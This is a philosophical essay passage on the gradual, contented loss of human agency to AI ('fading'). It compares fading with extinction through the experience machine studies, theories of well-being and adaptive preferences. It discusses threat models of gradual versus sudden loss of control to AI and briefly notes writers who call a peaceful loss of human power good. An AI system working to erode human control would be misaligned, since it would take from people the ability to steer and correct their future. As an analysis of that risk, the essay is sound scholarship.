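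Convergence Analysis suggests the sensible compromise of saying "extinction" when one means extinction. The wider term can then cover permanent fading too, but a writer who applies it to a particular trend should have to show that the loss would be large and lasting, not just that people have become more passive.

### What prevention requires

Fading differs most clearly from sudden extinction in how it might be prevented. Kasirzadeh argues that decisive risks need central control, similar to that of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses that could spread between banks.

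Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing sudden and gradual loss of control. To prevent a sudden loss, developers mostly have to act before a dangerous system exists, for example by halting work as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Acting that early is harder to justify for a gradual loss because people want the same capable AI that causes it. Most of the response therefore has to come later, as companies and governments decide how to use AI and how to look after the people it displaces.

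Chin compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Over several years, financial markets had come to rely on automated trading. Then one large sell order set off a chain of automated sales that erased almost $1 trillion in market value. Prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. The crash shows how slow changes can make a sudden failure possible, but it also gave investigators an obvious problem to study, which a fading society might never have.

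A regulator who looked for failures in such a society would find good hospitals, stable markets and satisfied customers. To detect fading, she would have to measure abilities that nobody needed. For instance, she could switch off a town's planning software for a week each year and see whether the staff could still do the work. Residents might reasonably object to paying for this test when nothing had ever gone wrong.

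Fading and extinction also differ in how much people can learn from their mistakes. Bostrom pointed out that humanity learned by trial and error to manage familiar dangers, such as epidemics and accidents. Extinction allows no second attempt, while fading might allow dozens over a century or more, although each generation could be less able to learn from them than the one before. For whimpers caused by evolution, Bostrom thought the only practical remedy might be to stop the process before it began. Applying that advice to fading would mean restricting things people enjoy because of a forecast, long before anyone could show it was right.

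Bostrom argues for a less drastic way to act early. People may be deeply mistaken about what is worth wanting, so he thinks they should preserve their ability to recognise value and to steer the future. He imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal at the time but was dismally flawed. The fading scenario carries the same danger, except that people make the choice gradually and may lose the ability to reconsider it along the way.

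This gives people a reason to protect their ability to change course even if they disagree about whether fading would be bad. Someone who thinks a life guided by software could be very good still has reason to want her grandchildren to be able to leave it if she is wrong. She might support keeping some schools, courts and councils that people can run themselves, while using as much software as she likes at home.

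## Whether a contented but powerless humanity would be a disaster

Suppose the fading is permanent, everyone is comfortable and nobody wants to turn back. Someone who still considers this a disaster needs an argument about what makes life good. The argument has four steps:

1. A good life needs more than pleasant experience.
2. Agency is part of what else it needs.
3. Permanent fading would take agency from nearly everyone.
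4. It would therefore be a very great loss, even if people were content.

Step 3 describes the scenario, so the dispute is over steps 1 and 2 and how large a loss they imply. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes people as "happy slaves" to a very capable AI that decides what they eat, whom they date and how they vote. It predicts that life without autonomy would lose any coherent subjective meaning. But people who felt that way would hardly be content, so this doesn't address the harder case of people who remain content. KunYuan, who founded an AI research company in Singapore, makes the claim about value more directly, arguing that even if people stayed alive and their institutions ran efficiently, humanity would no longer be "the subject of its own future".

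### The experience machine

The best-known test of step 1 is *The Experience Machine*, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974). In it, a machine could give you any experience you like. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know you were in the tank. Others could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

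Nozick expected readers to refuse a life of simulated experiences in a tank. He thought people want to do things as well as feel that they have done them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in touch with a reality that people did not make. He also thought there would be no fact about whether a man who had spent years in the tank was brave or kind.

People in the fading scenario live in the real world, unlike someone floating in the tank of Nozick's experience machine. That thought experiment therefore tests the value of contact with reality better than it tests the value of agency. Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever its user would have produced. A town run by planning software is closer to this second machine. He was most disturbed by all these machines' "living of our lives for us". In a 1989 version, he added that people want to choose freely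 and not just seem to.

Most people refuse Nozick's original experience machine. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 84% of students who considered the machine preferred reality. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of philosophers who answered the question in 2020 would not enter and 13% would.

But people may refuse because they don't want to give up the life they have. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) links it to people valuing a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed the choice. In his scenario, as retold in The Chronicle of Higher Education, a stranger comes to your door, tells you that your whole life has been a computer program and asks whether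 you would like to be unplugged.

The table combines De Brigard's two results with others from Weijers, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017), and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018).

| Choice | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay in a machine or leave for life in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Stay in a machine or leave for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
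| Choose for a stranger who has spent half his life in each, when the machine is far more enjoyable | About 80 students | 55% |
| Choose for the same stranger, when both lives are equally enjoyable | 81 people online | 10% |
| Enter a more enjoyable machine yourself | 140 people online | 42% |
| Enter it after all your family and friends have entered their own | 101 people online | 68% |

If people cared mainly about reality, far more than half of De Brigard's students should have left for Monaco. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still attributes the usual refusal to status quo bias and risk aversion, and notes that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But students who left for Monaco would also have lost everyone they knew, and it is not irrational to mind that. The last two rows suggest that relationships are a large part of reality's appeal.

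Rowland replied that Weijers's stranger had to choose between reality and a much more enjoyable life. Someone could value reality and still think so much extra pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland made the two lives equally pleasant, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that participants could not call the lives equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

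A more serious problem is that people give up no pleasure by choosing reality in Rowland's version. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality, in case she is wrong. The result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would sacrifice for it. We also need a further argument to get from what people value to what is valuable, since most people value wealth too.

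These experiments provide even less evidence about step 2. Weijers came closest to testing it, though by accident. About 60% of participants recommended the machine in an earlier version of the stranger's choice, where people inside really made their own decisions, and 55% did in the later version, where people only seemed to make them. A difference that small between two groups of about a hundred students could easily be chance. In a study by Hindriks and Douven, replacing the machine with a pill raised acceptance from 29% to 53%. The pill gives people pleasure without changing how they perceive the world, so in that respect it resembles the fading scenario more than the machine does.

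People may also judge a whole world differently from their own place in it. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant pleasure, and only 5.3% called it a good future that we should want. The machine she described produced a heroin-like high with no virtual world, which may have put people off. Still, her result is compatible with Weijers's 68%, because a woman whose loved ones have all gone into a machine may be best off following them, even if she would never have chosen a world in which everybody went.

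Status quo bias also affects how much weight the contentment of a powerless society deserves. People born into that society would be used to having software run things, and might refuse to leave for the same reason that people today refuse to enter the experience machine.

### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being (what makes a life good for the person living it) into three kinds. In PhilPeople's survey, 53% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards objective list theories, 19% desire satisfaction and 13% hedonism.

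**Hedonism** counts only pleasure and pain. If the payroll clerk enjoys her days as much as she would have enjoyed a more independent life, she has lost nothing, and if she enjoys them more, she has gained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a difficulty for the simplest version, which implies that an oyster that felt very faint pleasure for long enough would have a better life than a fulfilled human who lived to 80. Some hedonists accept this. John Stuart Mill instead ranked some pleasures above others by quality, which would count against a life of watching short videos, but people in a powerless society could still enjoy higher pleasures such as reading Shakespeare.

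Hedonists can best defend their view by explaining why agency seems to matter in itself. People who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it, so they may be happier if they believe that deciding and achieving things are worthwhile in themselves. Choice can also affect happiness directly. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) finds that people who leave work voluntarily may be much better off than those forced out, even in the same material circumstances. A hedonist therefore has reason to protect people's choices when AI takes over their work. But people in the fading scenario give up their agency voluntarily, one convenience at a time, so this finding gives little reason to expect them to be unhappy.

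Desire theories measure well-being by how far people get what they want. They can readily explain why people refuse the experience machine, because someone who wants to write a novel does not get her wish by hallucinating that she has written one. They have more trouble when people's preferences change. Suppose a woman has ten strong wants and fulfils six. Her feed then gives her a hundred small wants and satisfies all of them. If every satisfied want counts, even a little, these theories imply that the feed has improved her life.

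Derek Parfit described a similar case, in which a drug gives no pleasure but makes the user strongly want more of it every morning. The drug is free and always available, so an addict could satisfy that desire for life, but that seems to be no reason to start taking it. A desire theorist can answer by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole. If the woman wants to be someone who makes her own decisions, losing that ability is a serious loss to her. If she no longer wants that, this version of the theory implies that nothing is wrong.

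Another version is based on what people would want if they knew the facts. An orphan raised in a monastery might choose to remain a monk because he cannot picture life as a gardener, and people raised with AI companions might be unable to picture running a town. But they might not change their minds even with full information. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. If satisfying informed preferences is enough to make a life go well, her life is going well, and so is an informed clerk's.

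**Objective list theories** hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. If autonomy is on the list, its gradual loss is bad even for people who never miss it. Nozick held this kind of view about contact with reality, which he thought mattered whether or not people desired it.

On a hybrid theory, the goods on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them. Giving a contented clerk more control over her life might then do her no good, but she could still be worse off than if she had grown up to have and enjoy that control.

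These theories also differ over who loses. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts the philosophers James Griffin and Martha Nussbaum. On Griffin's account, if software manipulated only nine town councillors, only they would lose autonomy. Nussbaum counts control over one's surroundings, including political control, as part of a good life, so everyone the council governed would lose something. The two accounts largely agree about who loses when the gradual loss of agency affects nearly everyone.

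### Whether consent settles the matter

People in the fading scenario accept their lives. An adult's acceptance ordinarily matters a great deal, but it matters less if she wants only what she can get.

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable against theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies its members' wants. Such theories imply that the fox loses nothing by going without grapes, even though his preference is adaptive, meaning he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. The fox also wrongly believes the grapes are sour. If he had simply lost his taste for them, he would have no false belief to correct. People who gradually lost their agency could likewise stop wanting it without believing anything false.

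Adapting to circumstances is often sensible. A runner who loses a leg may come to love swimming, and Stoics and Buddhists train themselves to want less. Elster's criticism is stronger when a person's desires change without their knowledge and the change hides an injustice.

Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to people who had got used to poverty or oppression. Sen accepted that happiness matters but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, denied that it must be the only thing that does. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum argued that habit, fear and low expectations can distort even what people wish for their own lives. She described a government programme that led women to question conditions they had been satisfied with. When asked what had changed most, they answered, "We are cleaner now." Nussbaum (2001), *Adaptive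 preferences and women's options*, concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Both Sen and Nussbaum preferred to ask what people are able to do and be.

The fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes after losing access to them, but the first generation in the fading scenario stops wanting to run things while it still can. The fable fits their grandchildren better, since they grow up with no realistic chance of running anything and learn not to want it.

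Critics of Sen and Nussbaum argue that many deprived people never preferred their lives to better ones. They made the best of what they had, and would have taken something better if they had known about it and been able to get it. A town could test for this by letting some residents run its services themselves for a few years, then asking whether they wanted to hand them back to the software. If most did, it would be hard to describe their earlier contentment as resignation.

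Another objection is that calling contented people deceived is paternalistic. It is also often inaccurate. Nozick imagined a man whose family and friends only pretend to love and admire him, and thought few parents would want such a life for their children. Unlike that man, a woman with an AI companion may know that it is software. People who pity her have also adapted to their circumstances, since they grew up in societies that rewarded effort and independence.

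Still, believing that someone has lost something good does not give anyone the right to force it on them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person can hold a demanding view of the good life while opposing all interference with how others live. She could think her neighbour wastes his evenings and still defend his right to do so.

### Regret, and people who cannot feel it

A man who looks back on ten years of evenings with his feed and wishes he had spent them differently has lost something by his own standards. Regret may seem a fairer test for this reason, because it leaves the verdict to the people concerned. But a lack of regret, like that of the whispering earring's wearers, proves little when the same system has shaped both a person's life and her opinion of it. Yet if critics treat a lack of regret as a symptom of the harm, no contented person could prove them wrong.

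The judgement of an earlier self is not a reliable substitute, since people can be wrong about what will suit them, like the man whose ambition to be a poet would have made him miserable. Mill thought the best judges were people who had experienced both kinds of pleasure. Someone who had spent years living independently and years living with constant guidance would be a better judge than someone who knew only one. But as human agency continued to fade, there would be fewer such people, and eventually none.

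A person might also change so much that she no longer exists to feel regret, which would be something like death. Nozick called plugging into his machine "a kind of suicide", and the philosopher Ben Bramble has worried that erasing someone's memory of entering it might replace her with a different consciousness. Fading is much less likely to have this effect, since people would keep their memories and families and change little in any one year.

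Most of the people affected would never have had much agency to lose. Their position is a little like that of people whose great-grandparents spoke a language that has since died out. They never had the language, so they don't miss its poems or jokes. Some would say they are poorer without it, others that they have a different language and are fine. Their lack of regret is consistent with both views, so the answer again depends on which theory of well-being is correct.

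### Comparing fading with extinction

How bad fading is compared with extinction depends on which theory of well-being one accepts and on what matters besides well-being. The table assumes that fading is permanent and that people remain as numerous, long-lived and happy as they would otherwise have been.

| View | How bad fading is compared with extinction |
|---|---|
| Total welfare, with hedonism | Not bad |
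| Total welfare, with desire satisfaction | Not bad if wants created by feeds count fully, otherwise a partial loss |
| Total welfare, with agency on an objective list | Much less bad, or nearly as bad if other goods depend on agency |
| Person-affecting ethics | Much less bad, or not bad at all with hedonism |
| Value placed on human achievement | Nearly as bad if people must do the achieving themselves |

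On a total view, the value of the future is the sum of the well-being in it. Suppose a good life scores 10, with 6 points for happiness, 2 for friendship and knowledge, and 2 for agency. If people gradually lost their agency but nothing else, each life would still score 8, and humanity would lose 20% of the value that extinction would destroy. The loss would come close to that of extinction only if losing agency also made the other goods worth much less. If happiness, friendship and knowledge were worth only a tenth as much to someone who does not direct her life, her score would fall to 0.8, a loss of 92%.

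Step 4 of the argument therefore works only if the other goods on the list lose most of their value without agency. That is harder to believe than the claim that agency belongs on the list. A small child has little agency, but few people think her happiness or her love for her brother is worth only a tenth of an adult's.

On a total view, fading could also be very bad because fewer people would exist. If a free humanity would have settled other planets and grown to a hundred times the population of a faded one, fading would lose 99% of the value even if every faded person were perfectly happy. A hedonist who holds the total view would have to accept this too. But the total might be higher after fading if AI systems could have good lives and more of them came to exist as a result. Some writers argue for this reason that a peaceful loss of human power could be good overall.

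Person-affecting ethics holds that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. Sudden extinction would kill the roughly 8 billion people alive today, who would lose 320 billion years of life if they had 40 years left on average. If a gradual loss of agency instead made the last ten years of each of those lives a fifth worse, the harm would be equivalent to losing 16 billion years, one-twentieth as much. If that process took a century, most people alive today would hardly notice it.

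Over a century, different habits would lead different couples to meet and have children at different times, so most people born into a society that had gradually lost its agency would not have existed otherwise. If their lives are worth living, it is difficult to say that the loss made them worse off, so on a person-affecting view, later generations add less to the case against it. Critics see this as a defect of person-affecting ethics, because by the same reasoning a policy that left the distant future much poorer would be excusable. On this view, extinction would also be less bad if it came gently. If everyone chose to have no children, humanity would die out without anyone being killed, and the main losses would fall on the last people to grow old.

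If Zvi Mowshowitz is right that people would not survive disempowerment for long, some generation would die early. A person-affecting view could count those deaths as heavily as deaths today, though not the absence of later generations.

The last row of the table concerns value that is not part of anyone's well-being. Some people care about extinction partly because it would end a long human project of science, art and attempts at justice. Machines could continue this work, so fading might do little harm to the project if all that matters is that the cures are found and the symphonies written. If people have to do the work themselves, fading would end the project almost as completely as extinction would, although people could still enjoy what earlier generations had made.

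Nozick's remarks about the shape of a life give this concern some support. He thought most people would give up some happiness to have a life that improved rather than one that declined, and one might feel the same about humanity's history. But his graph showed happiness, which might stay level or even rise while people did less and less for themselves. Someone who thinks humanity has achieved enough could see this as a well-earned retirement, though that comparison is less convincing for people born after the work stopped, who would never have worked.
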